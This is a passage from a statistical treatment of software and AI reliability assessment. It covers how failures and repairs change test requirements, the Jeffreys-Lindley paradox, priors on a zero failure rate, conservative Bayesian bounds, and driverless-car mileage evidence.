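Forecasts suffer more. The chance that the next m uses all succeed becomes approximately

(n/(n + m))²,

the square of its value after a clean record. The chance of another 10,000 successes falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of 100 million successes falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

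A failure also brings the limits from different priors closer together. The Jeffreys prior's limit rises from 1.9/n to 3.9/n, which is 18% below the uniform prior's limit, compared with 36% before the failure. The gap narrows because the two priors weigh extremely low rates very differently, and a failure is direct evidence against such rates.

### Restarting a test after a repair

In safety-critical work, a failure normally leads to a repair, and the assessor then has to decide how much more testing to require. Littlewood and Wright faced this problem in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator had offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. That takes 4,603 tests without a failure, and the plan was to run 5,000. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, and wanted any repaired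 version to pass the original test from the beginning.

The regulator considered this conservative because it didn't count the passes before the failure. But it also left out the failure itself. A failure on the first test is a reason to doubt the system's quality, and perhaps the team that built it.

Littlewood and Wright's alternative counts all earlier passes and failures. With a uniform prior, one failure raises the total number of tests needed from 4,602 to 6,635, wherever in the sequence it occurs. The repaired system must then pass 5,635 more tests in a row if the first failure came on test 1,000, but only 2,033 more if it came on test 4,602. The rule is stricter than starting again only if the failure comes before test 2,033.

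In the reactor project, running the tests in batches, one for each type of emergency, was more convenient than running them in random order. This meant the testers could not stop early when they saw a failure, because that failure might not have come first in a random sequence. They would have to finish all 4,602 tests before working out how many more they needed.

Littlewood and Wright preferred a second rule, which replaces the limit on the failure rate with a forecast. They set the required forecasts so that 4,602 tests without a failure would just meet them. The table shows the total number of tests needed.

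| Failures so far | 99% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 99% chance that the next 46 uses succeed | 82% chance that the next 1,000 uses succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

Under the forecasting rule, one failure roughly doubles the total number of tests because it squares the chance of success. Even if the failure comes on test 4,602, the repaired system must pass at least 4,627 more, so a failure always makes the next round of testing longer than the first. Littlewood and Wright also argue that users care about how the system will perform, and that it would be rash to treat the failure rate as 1 in 1,000 merely because that is its 99% limit.

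The forecasting rule also limits how much restarts can raise the chance of passing a bad system. A posterior depends only on how many tests passed and failed, so Bayesians need no correction for extending a test, but the frequentist risk still grows. Suppose the repairs do nothing and the failure rate stays at exactly 1 in 1,000. Under the rule in the first column of totals, the chance of passing rises from 1.0% to 1.6% with one restart and 2.1% with two, and it keeps rising. Under the 46-use rule, it never exceeds about 1.05%, however many restarts the assessor allows.

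Neither rule assumes that the repair made the software more reliable. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that software faults differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so removing one may make almost no difference. They admit that their rules are not cautious enough in another respect, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Retraining an AI model to fix one bad answer carries a similar risk, since it can change the model's answers to many other prompts.

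Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, proved that using what is known about the old version as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new one is certainly no worse. The change might turn very bad systems, which testing would soon expose, into moderately bad ones that often pass. With one of their example priors, reusing the old beliefs gives an average failure rate of 0.9 in 100,000 after 100,000 tests without failure. The least favourable beliefs that still treat the new version as no worse give 2.6 in 100,000.

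### Is the prior arbitrary?

The statistician Agresti recounts that R. A. Fisher objected in 1956 that a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. Someone who claims to know nothing about a failure rate could reasonably give equal probability to each tenfold range, so that a rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is as likely as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That prior needs a lower limit above zero, which also has to be chosen. The table compares four priors that could each represent ignorance, after 10,000 tests without a failure.

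| Prior | 95% limit | Chance that the next 10,000 uses succeed | Chance that the next 100 million uses succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.01% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9 in 10,000 | 71% | 1% |
| Equal for each tenfold range, down to 1 in a billion | 0.51 in 10,000 | 94% | 17% |
| Equal for each tenfold range, down to 1 in a trillion | 0.31 in 10,000 | 96% | 48% |

All four priors give a probability above 99.99% that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, so the choice of prior hardly matters for that claim. But the 95% limits differ by a factor of ten, and the forecasts for 100 million uses differ by a factor of almost 5,000. Extending the last prior to lower rates would raise its forecast further.

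Fisher's objection therefore holds against any claim that one of these priors is neutral. Winkler and colleagues reach the same conclusion for tests with no failures. They add that the uniform and Jeffreys priors both assign probability one half to failure rates above 50%, which is absurd for most systems anyone would consider certifying.

Their remedy is to state real beliefs openly in the prior. For the new contrast agent, they assume that the average risk of a serious reaction is 0.15%, the same as for the old agent, and that there is a 95% chance the risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both beliefs. After 167 patients without a reaction, this prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Most of that difference comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one, and a doctor who doubts the resemblance can reject the prior.

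Abandoning priors would not settle the long forecasts either, because 10,000 tests are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in a billion. A confidence bound avoids the disagreement only because it is not a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble about how to represent ignorance, but point out that such quibbles cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the testing and the target.

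A good track record with similar products can raise confidence in a new one. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, considered three hypothetical earlier products from the same family that had each met 10 million demands without failing. They used broad priors both for how reliable such products are and for how much they vary. In one case, the earlier products' records alone raised a new product's chance of surviving 10 million demands from 6% to 75%. The new product's own record of 10 million failure-free demands would alone have raised the chance to 96%, and both kinds of evidence together to 99%.

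Littlewood and Wright obtained a much higher figure, 97%, by assuming from the start that the family's average failure rate was at most 1 in 100,000. But under that assumption, the chance was already 97% before they counted the earlier products' success. They regard exposing such assumptions as a main purpose of the model, because an expert who claims great confidence from past experience then has to defend the prior that produces it.

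## Testing whether the failure rate is exactly zero: the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

A smooth prior cannot make it credible that a system will never fail. An assessor can instead reserve some prior probability for a failure rate of exactly zero, spread the rest over positive rates, and compare the two hypotheses with a Bayes factor. But Bayes factors for a single exact value can conflict with p-values, and the conflict grows with the amount of data. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox.

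### The original paradox

In the classic case, a scientist takes n readings of a quantity θ, each with a random error of known standard deviation σ, and asks whether θ is exactly zero. The average of the readings has a standard error of σ/√n. Let t be the number of standard errors between the average and zero. If t is 1.96, the two-sided p-value is 5% whatever n is, and by convention the scientist rejects the hypothesis that θ is zero.

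A Bayesian also has to say what θ might be if it is not zero. Suppose the prior in that case is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives the Bayes factor in favour of zero as

√(1 + n) × e^(−nt²/(2(1 + n))).

With t fixed, the exponential soon settles at about 0.15, while the square root grows without limit.

| Readings, with t = 1.96 | p-value | Bayes factor for zero | Probability of zero, from even odds |
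|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.58 | 37% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 16,818 | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 1 million | 5% | 147 | 99.3% |

In Robert's example, a test on 16,818 readings rejects zero at the 5% level, yet the same data make zero 95% probable. If the scientist starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of zero, 164 readings are enough to produce this conflict.

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys explained this by comparing two coincidences. An average two standard errors from zero is a mild coincidence if θ is zero. It is a greater coincidence if θ could have been anywhere in a wide range, because the average landed so close to zero. As n grows, the standard error shrinks, so two standard errors is a smaller distance from zero. The second coincidence therefore becomes greater, while the first stays the same.

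Dennis Lindley called the conflict a paradox in 1957. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) show in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that Jeffreys had published it by 1935 and returned to it often, including in his 1939 book *Theory of Probability*. Jeffreys thought the growth with n was a merit, because the more thoroughly we search for something without finding it, the more reason we have to believe it does not exist. He also expected the two methods to reach opposite decisions very rarely.

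*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, taken from the philosopher Jan Sprenger, in which the p-value and the Bayes factor support opposite conclusions. In an experiment on alleged psychokinesis, a subject tried to influence a random generator and scored 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials, or 50.018%. The p-value for a rate of exactly 50% is 0.0003, but the Bayes factor favours 50% by about 19 to 1.

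Lindley's paper spread the alternative evenly over an interval but left the interval's length out of the formula, a slip that M. S. Bartlett corrected the same year. With the length included, the Bayes factor for the null is proportional to it. An alternative spread over the whole number line therefore gives the null infinite support, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, take the paradox itself to be this effect, in which the posterior probability of the null tends to one as the alternative widens.

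### A limit of 1 in 10,000 and 120 failures

The same conflict can arise with failure rates. Suppose a certifier's limit is 1 failure in 10,000 tests, and a million tests produce 120 failures. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, we would expect 100 failures, and would see 120 or more about 3% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level would therefore reject the hypothesis that the rate is within the limit.

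Suppose a Bayesian compares a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 with a uniform prior over all rates from 0 to 1. If the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of 120 failures is 0.56%. The uniform prior makes every count from zero to a million equally likely, so it gives 120 failures a probability of about one in a million. The Bayes factor therefore favours the exact rate by about 5,600 to 1. Starting from even odds, the Bayesian becomes 99.98% sure that the system's failure rate is exactly at the limit.

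The data favour some neighbouring rates over 1 in 10,000. For example, 120 failures are 6.5 times more probable at a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. The uniform alternative is less well supported than 1 in 10,000 because it gives almost all its probability to rates that would have produced thousands of failures. Narrowing the alternative has the effect Bartlett described.

| Alternative: rates spread evenly from 0 to | Bayes factor for exactly 1 in 10,000 |
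|---|---|
| 1 | 5,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 1.1 |

More testing makes the conflict worse. With 10,200 failures in 100 million tests, the p-value is about 2%, but the Bayes factor in favor of the null hypothesis over the uniform alternative rises to about 54,000.

A certifier usually wants to know whether the rate is above or below the limit, and the two methods agree on that question. With a uniform prior that gives no single rate special probability, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 after 120 failures is 2.3%, close to the p-value of 2.8%. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) credits Casella and Berger with the general point that one-sided tests without a point null remove much of the conflict.

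The problem in this example comes from singling out one failure rate without a reason. It would be odd to believe that a system fails exactly once in 10,000 uses rather than 1.01 times.

### Why zero gets a probability of its own

Zero is different because a system without a fault has a failure rate of exactly zero. The claim that a system never fails also resembles a scientific law, such as "all ravens are black", and Jeffreys's tests grew out of a puzzle about such laws.

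Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the puzzle to an article by the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1918. Broad considered a population of N things and gave equal prior probability to every possible number of them with some property. If the first m things examined all have it, the probability that all N do is

(m + 1)/(N + 1).

The uniform prior gives the same forecast after an unbroken run of successes. Jeffreys found such results preposterous, because they would mean that nobody could be fairly sure that apple trees always bear apples without inspecting nearly all of them.

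Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch answered Broad in articles between 1919 and 1923. Under Broad's prior, a law that covers N cases has a probability of only 1/(N + 1), so when N is large the law is almost certainly false before any data are collected. Wrinch and Jeffreys instead gave the law a positive prior probability that does not depend on N, so a moderate sample can make the law highly probable.

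This argument shows that an assessor who wants to learn whether a system never fails must not rule out that possibility at the start. It does not establish how probable the possibility is. Jeffreys often used a prior probability of one half for a new physical law, but an assessor needs separate reasons to choose a figure for software.

### Bayes factors after a clean record

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane solved the case of a clean record in a paper published in 1932, three years before Jeffreys's first tests. Let k be the prior probability that the failure rate is zero. If it is zero, a clean record is certain. If it is not, and the prior over the other rates is uniform, a clean record has a probability of 1/(n + 1). Bayes' rule then gives a posterior probability for zero of

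(n + 1)k/(nk + 1).

After n tests without a failure, the Bayes factor in favor of a zero failure rate is n + 1. After 10,000 such tests, an assessor who began with a 50% probability that the rate is zero reaches 99.99%. One who began at 1% reaches 99%, and one who began at 1 in 10,000 reaches 50%. Haldane observed that this probability tends to one as n grows, however small the prior probability k is. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) notes that Lindley's version also holds for any positive prior probability of the null, and concludes that the Bayesian method can be stretched beyond the point of being useful.

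In one of his examples, Haldane wrote that there were good but inconclusive reasons to believe that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1, and that very large samples contained none. Less than two months after he submitted the paper, Harold Urey's team reported deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of 2.01. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, but earlier methods could not detect it.

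If the failure rate is zero, a clean record is certain, so the Bayes factor for zero is one divided by the probability of a clean record under the alternative. It can be large only if failures were likely under the alternative. Under a uniform alternative, at least one failure in 10,000 tests is almost certain, since the probability of none is 1 in 10,001.

With the Jeffreys prior as the alternative, the Bayes factor is about √(πn). A prior that gives equal probability to each tenfold range of failure rates makes it much smaller. If that prior runs from 1 in a billion up to 1, more than half of its probability lies below 1 in 10,000, where a system would often pass 10,000 tests.

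| Clean tests | Uniform alternative | Jeffreys alternative | Equal for each tenfold range, down to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 177 | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 1,000,001 | 1,772 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000,001 | 56,050 | 94 |

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the evidence that the failure rate is exactly zero is either overwhelming or barely worth mentioning, depending on the prior for nonzero rates. Under the prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold range of rates, extending the lower limit to 1 in a trillion reduces the Bayes factor for zero from 1.9 to 1.5.

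Forecasts vary just as much. The next table gives the chance that 100 million uses all succeed after 10,000 clean tests.

| Prior probability of zero | Uniform alternative | Jeffreys alternative | Equal for each tenfold range, down to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 17% |
| 1% | 99% | 65% | 18% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 99.4% | 71% |

With a uniform alternative, putting half the prior probability on a failure rate of exactly zero raises the forecast from 1 in 10,000 to 99.99%, even though the test results are the same. Putting just 1% there has almost the same effect.

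The uniform prior gives the most pessimistic forecast when zero has no probability of its own and the most optimistic when it does, because it puts very little probability on very low positive rates. A system is likely to survive 100 million uses only if its failure rate is zero or very low, so the prior makes survival very unlikely unless some probability is reserved for zero. When some is reserved, zero becomes almost the only explanation for 10,000 passes. An assessor who picks the uniform prior to be cautious can therefore end up claiming to be nearly certain that the system will never fail.

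### What the conflict becomes

In Lindley's version of the paradox, a significance test rejects the null while the Bayes factor supports it. That cannot happen when the null is a failure rate of zero and testing produced no failures. Under that null, a record with no failures has probability 1, so the p-value is 1 and no frequentist test rejects the null.

The two methods disagree about whether small positive rates remain plausible. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound is 3 in 10,000, so it doesn't rule out any lower rate. A Bayesian who began with even odds that the rate was exactly zero, and a uniform prior over positive rates, now assigns a total probability of only 0.01% to all positive rates. A rate of 1 in a million is therefore entirely compatible with the results under the confidence bound but practically excluded under the Bayesian analysis.

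Before any testing, the uniform prior gave all rates below 1 in a million a combined probability of 1 in a million. The tests did not exclude these rates, because testing barely distinguishes them from zero.

The Bayes factor for a zero failure rate over a uniform alternative also grows faster here than in the measurement problem, as n rather than √n. This is because the range of plausible rates after n tests without a failure narrows as 1/n rather than 1/√n.

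A single genuine failure ends the conflict, because it refutes a rate of zero no matter how probable that rate was before. With a uniform alternative, the chance of getting through 100 million uses without a failure then drops from 99.99% to 1 in 100 million. In the measurement problem, no reading is impossible under the null, so no single reading can refute it in this way. A certifier who assigns prior probability to a rate of exactly zero therefore has to be very sure of how the scoring works, because one false alarm from an automated judge would wrongly refute the claim that the rate is zero.

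### Stricter thresholds for larger tests

Jeffreys argued that the paradox shows that fixing the significance level is a mistake. In one of his tables, the evidence begins to favor the alternative over the null at 2.04 standard errors with 100 observations and at 3.33 with 100,000. Egon Pearson accepted in 1953 that lowering the permitted error rate as n increases was "quite legitimate". Wagenmakers and Ly point out that a frequentist who minimizes a weighted sum of the rates of false rejections and missed effects, rather than fixing the first at 5%, will also lower the false rejection rate as n increases.

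The Bayes factor favours a rate of 1 in 10,000 over the uniform alternative until there are 149 failures, which corresponds to a significance level of about 3 in a million. A frequentist who used that threshold would not reject that rate at 120 failures either.

A stricter significance level doesn't help when testing finds no failures. A failure rate of zero already passes at every level, so there is no rejection to prevent. A stricter level also raises the upper confidence bound, which leaves more positive rates consistent with the data. After 10,000 tests without a failure, lowering the level from 5% to 1 in 10,000 raises the bound from 3.0 to 9.2 failures per 10,000 tests.

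Both Robert and Ormerod and colleagues add that the paradox depends on holding the p-value fixed as n grows, which rarely happens with real data. If the null is true, the p-value varies at random between 0 and 1. If the null is false, t keeps growing, and eventually both methods reject the null. The two methods therefore rarely disagree in very large samples.

With clean records, however, the p-value for a zero failure rate is always 1, so no one has to hold it fixed as the number of tests grows. The two methods agree once a failure appears, but a system that fails once in a million uses takes a million tests on average to produce one. If testing stops at 10,000, 99% of such systems will have no failures and a Bayes factor of 10,001 in favor of a failure rate of exactly zero. A guarantee of getting the right answer in the long run is therefore of little use to a certifier who runs far fewer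 tests than that would take.

### A small range instead of zero

Many statisticians object to the exact null hypothesis. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox to using a single value to represent a small range of acceptable values. Robert (2022), in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, notes that replacing the point with an interval allows a single prior to cover both hypotheses.

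Wagenmakers and Ly reply that replacing the point null does not remove the paradox. They give the null hypothesis a prior concentrated around zero, with no point mass there. As n grows with the p-value fixed, the Bayes factor still comes to favour the null, although the support levels off at the ratio of the two priors' widths instead of growing without bound.

Reserving prior probability for a tiny range of failure rates can strongly affect the result, even when that range is not just the single point zero. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, and the system completes 10,000 tests without a failure. An assessor with a uniform prior over all rates from 0 to 1 then gives the claim a probability of about 1%. Another assessor, who spreads half the prior probability evenly between zero and 1 in a million and the other half evenly from 0 to 1, gives it 99.99%, although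 certifying that limit at 95% confidence would take three million tests without a failure.

It does change the forecast for the next 100 million uses. The second assessor now gives a 1% chance that all of them will succeed, while an assessor who put half the probability on a rate of exactly zero gave 99.99%. Even a rate of 1 in 10 million would produce about ten failures in that many uses.

Cousins argues that physicists can safely treat a small range as a point if it is much narrower than the precision of the measurement. Proton decay is an extreme case. Physicists took the standard theory to predict a rate of exactly zero until 1976, when Gerard 't Hooft found a mechanism that allows the decay. The predicted rate contains a factor of about 10^−187, so treating it as zero makes no difference to anything anyone will observe. For an AI system, however, a failure rate too small to show up in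 testing can still mean many failures in use. In that case, treating the rate as zero is a good approximation for analysing the test but a bad one for predicting what happens after release.

### Asking a different question

Another response is that the methods do not conflict. A p-value measures how surprising the data are under one hypothesis, while a Bayes factor compares two, so a result can be surprising under the null and even more surprising under the alternative. Wagenmakers and Ly show that, with enough data, the same Bayesian can be confident both that there is no effect and that the effect, if there is one, is positive rather than negative.

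This describes the clean record accurately, but neither a confidence bound nor a Bayes factor directly gives a certifier the number of failures to expect in use. In his 2013 reply to the paradox, Aris Spanos instead uses severity to ask how large a departure from the null the test could have detected.

The statistician José Bernardo, whose approach Cousins reviews, would drop the special probability for the null and ask how much would be lost by acting as if the null were true. After 10,000 clean tests, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Acting as if the rate were zero then ignores about a 1% chance of a failure over the next 100 uses, but about 10,000 expected failures over the next 100 million. Whether zero is a useful simplification therefore depends on how much use will follow and how bad each failure would be, neither of which can be determined from the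 test record alone.

### Alternatives close to zero

The remaining proposals change the alternative. Bartlett suggested in 1957 that the alternative's width might shrink as the planned sample grows, since people who expect a small effect collect more data. D. R. Cox later argued that tests worth doing usually involve a null that is nearly true or an alternative fairly close to it. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) builds priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, so the Bayes factor no longer depends on n.

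Letting the alternative's range shrink as n grows works badly when no test fails. If the alternative always covers rates from 0 to 3/n, the Bayes factor for zero is 3.2 after a hundred tests without a failure and still 3.2 after a billion. Wagenmakers and Ly make the general objection that, under such a prior, no amount of data can strongly support the null. They add that sample sizes often depend on money or convenience, which have no bearing on the size of the effect. Jeffreys had dismissed the idea as early as 1937.

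An alternative that favours low rates but stays fixed as testing continues avoids these objections. If the assessor believes that the failure rate from any remaining fault is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 in 1,000, 10,000 failure-free tests give a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a zero rate. If the upper limit is 1 in 10,000, the same tests give a Bayes factor of 1.6. More failure-free testing still strengthens the case for zero, but only by ruling out rates that the assessor considered plausible.

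Wagenmakers and Ly warn that people can easily complain after seeing the results that the alternative was too wide, and that such complaints could be used to defend any alternative against any data. This warning applies less strongly to certification, because developers have usually fixed the easily found failures before a system reaches its final tests, and an assessor can write down a realistic range for the rate of the remaining failures before testing begins.

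A search for a forbidden particle decay shows how much the alternative's range matters. In the 1980s, physicists looked for neutral kaons decaying into a muon and an electron. Earlier work had ruled out a probability above 1 in 100 million per kaon decay, and the first version of the new experiment found no sign of the decay at a sensitivity of about 1 in 100 billion. We can treat this result as 100 billion kaon decays with no forbidden ones. If the alternative spreads the possible probabilities evenly from zero to 1 in 100 million, the Bayes factor in favor of zero is about 1,000. Cousins judged that scale plausible, but he also says that many physicists think in orders of magnitude. If the alternative gives equal probability to each tenfold range between 10^−17 and 10^−8, the Bayes factor is only 1.6.

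An assessor can limit how strongly a clean record supports a failure rate of exactly zero without specifying the full prior over nonzero rates. Suppose the assessor thinks that, if the system can fail at all, there is a 10% chance that its failure rate is below 1 in a million. At any such rate, 10,000 tests all pass at least 99% of the time. If the rate is not zero, a clean record therefore has a probability of at least 9.9%, so the Bayes factor for zero cannot exceed 10.1. From even odds, the probability of zero can rise to 91% at most, however the assessor spreads the other 90% of that prior over higher rates.

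Raising that ceiling requires either enough tests to detect failure rates below 1 in a million or a reason from outside the tests to think such rates are unlikely.

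## Starting from a belief that the system may be fault-free

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have reasons other than test results to think that a program may never fail. They may have proved parts of it correct, or it may be so simple that its designers had a fair chance of getting everything right. Some express this belief as a probability of perfection and ask how much a record without failures can raise it.

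### The probability of perfection

In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) call a system perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, so its failure rate there is exactly zero. The probability of perfection is an assessor's probability that the system is perfect. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) prefer the term "fault-freeness" and count only faults that could make the system unsafe, so a program with a misspelt menu could still count as fault-free.

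A claim that a program is fault-free also has the advantage of not depending on how often each input occurs. If the program handles every possible input correctly, the claim still holds when a new customer uses the program differently, whereas a failure rate measured for one customer may be wrong for the next.

Engineers also want the probability that a channel is fault-free when they assess systems with two channels, such as a reactor's protection system in which either channel can shut the reactor down. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates is unsafe, because an emergency that defeats one channel may also be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby found that it is safe to multiply the first channel's failure rate by the probability that the second is imperfect. If a complex channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and a very simple backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair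 fails on at most 1 in 100,000. This requires that, given those two numbers, the first channel's failure on a particular demand is independent of whether the backup is perfect.

### Evidence for perfection

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two arguments that could support a high probability of perfection. The first is a track record of similar products, built by the same organisation with the same process, that turned out to be fault-free. The second combines the expected number of faults before checking with the share that checking removes. Suppose programs of a certain kind contain two faults on average before checking, and the checks remove 95% of them. The programs then have 0.1 faults left on average, so at least 90% of them have none.

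Both arguments depend on data that hardly anyone has. A long run without trouble does not prove that the earlier products were fault-free, and a new product may differ from them in some way that matters. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting the statistics needed to estimate the probability of perfection, even where perfection was plausible. They also warned against treating a formal proof as certainty. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong, and the computer that runs the program may not behave as the proof assumes.

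They therefore wanted realistic tests even for software that is 99% likely to be perfect, because that figure doesn't measure how badly the software would behave if it did have a defect. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, so a single realistic test would have exposed it.

The belief that a system may be fault-free is even harder to justify for machine learning. With conventional software, an assessor can trace the design back to the requirements and check the steps. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that assessors cannot verify a learned system this way. A trained network gets its behaviour from data, and nobody wrote down a reason for each part of it. A language model often lacks even a precise specification to verify it against, since judges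 can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

For driverless cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests basing the belief on a simpler part of the system. A car can carry a separate safety subsystem that brings it to a stop when something goes wrong. If that subsystem uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and confidence in it can support confidence in the whole car. The paper proposes starting from the share of similar subsystems, verified in similar ways, that proved free of safety faults in long use, and then lowering that figure to allow for doubts about the data.

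### Finding the worst prior

An assessor with this sort of evidence might reasonably say, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, because it leaves open how the 90% is spread below that rate and how the other 10% is spread above it. Choosing a convenient one, such as a Beta prior, adds beliefs that the assessor never expressed, and these can determine the answer when no failures have been observed.

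Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with the stated belief and reports the lowest resulting posterior confidence in the claim.

Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and suppose the claim is that the rate is at most b, where b is larger than ε. Multiply the prior probability of each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the probability of a clean record in n independent tests, and let A be the total for rates up to b and B the total for rates above b. By Bayes' rule, the posterior confidence in the claim is A/(A + B). The worst prior makes A as small as possible and B as large as possible, which takes three steps:

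1. The probability θ belongs somewhere between 0 and ε. Within that range, a clean record is least likely at ε, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. This contributes θ(1 − ε)^n to A.
2. The remaining 1 − θ belongs above ε. Any of it between ε and b would add to A, so the worst prior puts it all above b.
3. Above b, a clean record is most likely at rates barely higher than b. Putting all of 1 − θ there makes B equal to (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n.

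The least possible confidence that the rate is at most b is therefore

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The table applies this to the running example of 10,000 failure-free tests, for assessors with different levels of confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

| Claim: failure rate at most | Starting confidence 10% | Starting confidence 50% | Starting confidence 90% |
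|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.96% | 99.995% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 11% | 52% | 91% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tests convince all three assessors that the system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. They barely change the assessors' confidence that it meets a limit of 1 in 50,000, because 10,000 tests can hardly distinguish that rate from 1 in 100,000.

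Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean tests needed to reach a confidence c:

n ≈ ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (b − ε).

### Driverless cars

Zhao, Robu and colleagues used this formula to reconsider a well-known RAND Corporation study of how far driverless cars must travel to prove that they are safe. One mile counts as one test and a death as a failure. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In their example, a company aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The company wants 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

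| Method | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Classical confidence bound | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.9 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.1 | 476 million |

Although the method is designed to be pessimistic, it requires only a quarter of the classical mileage when θ = 0.9, because the company starts out 90% confident that its cars are a hundred times safer than necessary. The road test only has to raise its confidence in the weaker claim, that the cars are as safe as necessary, to 95%. A company that started out 95% confident would need no test. The two methods require the same mileage when θ is about 0.49.

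A test of 69 million miles is also fairly easy to pass, since cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing it without a death. A sceptic who began with θ = 0.1 could be only 19% confident after the same result. The shorter test is therefore only as good as the evidence for θ, and the paper describes the problem of supporting such strong prior beliefs as unsolved.

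Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States have now driven about as far as the classical method requires, which is 275 million miles. They had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, the total would have passed 275 million in July and reached about 360 million by early December.

But people have died in crashes involving these cars. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Although another car struck the victim in both cases,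 leaving these deaths out would bias the comparison, because the human rate divides all road deaths by all miles driven, whoever was at fault.

With two deaths, the classical bound requires 578 million miles. The conservative method with θ = 0.9 requires about 3 billion, which would take Waymo roughly 13 more years at its current pace. The conservative requirement rises so steeply because a death changes which prior is worst. After a clean record, the worst prior places probability θ on ε, the highest rate the stated belief allows. After a death, it places θ on the lowest possible rate, where a death is least likely. Zhao, Robu and colleagues set that minimum at one death in a million billion miles, reasoning that a tyre or an engine can always fail. If they had allowed a rate of zero, no mileage would be enough after a single death.

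At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, which is still too few to show much. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, and that its figures come from city streets, whereas the human rate in the table covers all roads. Crashes that cause at least a serious injury are more common, and Waymo reports 95% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. That is much better evidence about serious crashes, but estimating a death rate from it requires assuming what fraction of those crashes are fatal.

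### Why testing cannot support a bound below ε

The last row of the first table is zero for every assessor and would stay zero with more testing. An assessor who says only that the rate is probably at most 1 in 100,000 has not ruled out a prior in which every possible rate is 1 in 100,000 or higher. That prior gives zero probability to rates below 1 in a million, and no clean record can raise that probability. In the car example, no mileage can show that the cars are more than a hundred times safer than human drivers.

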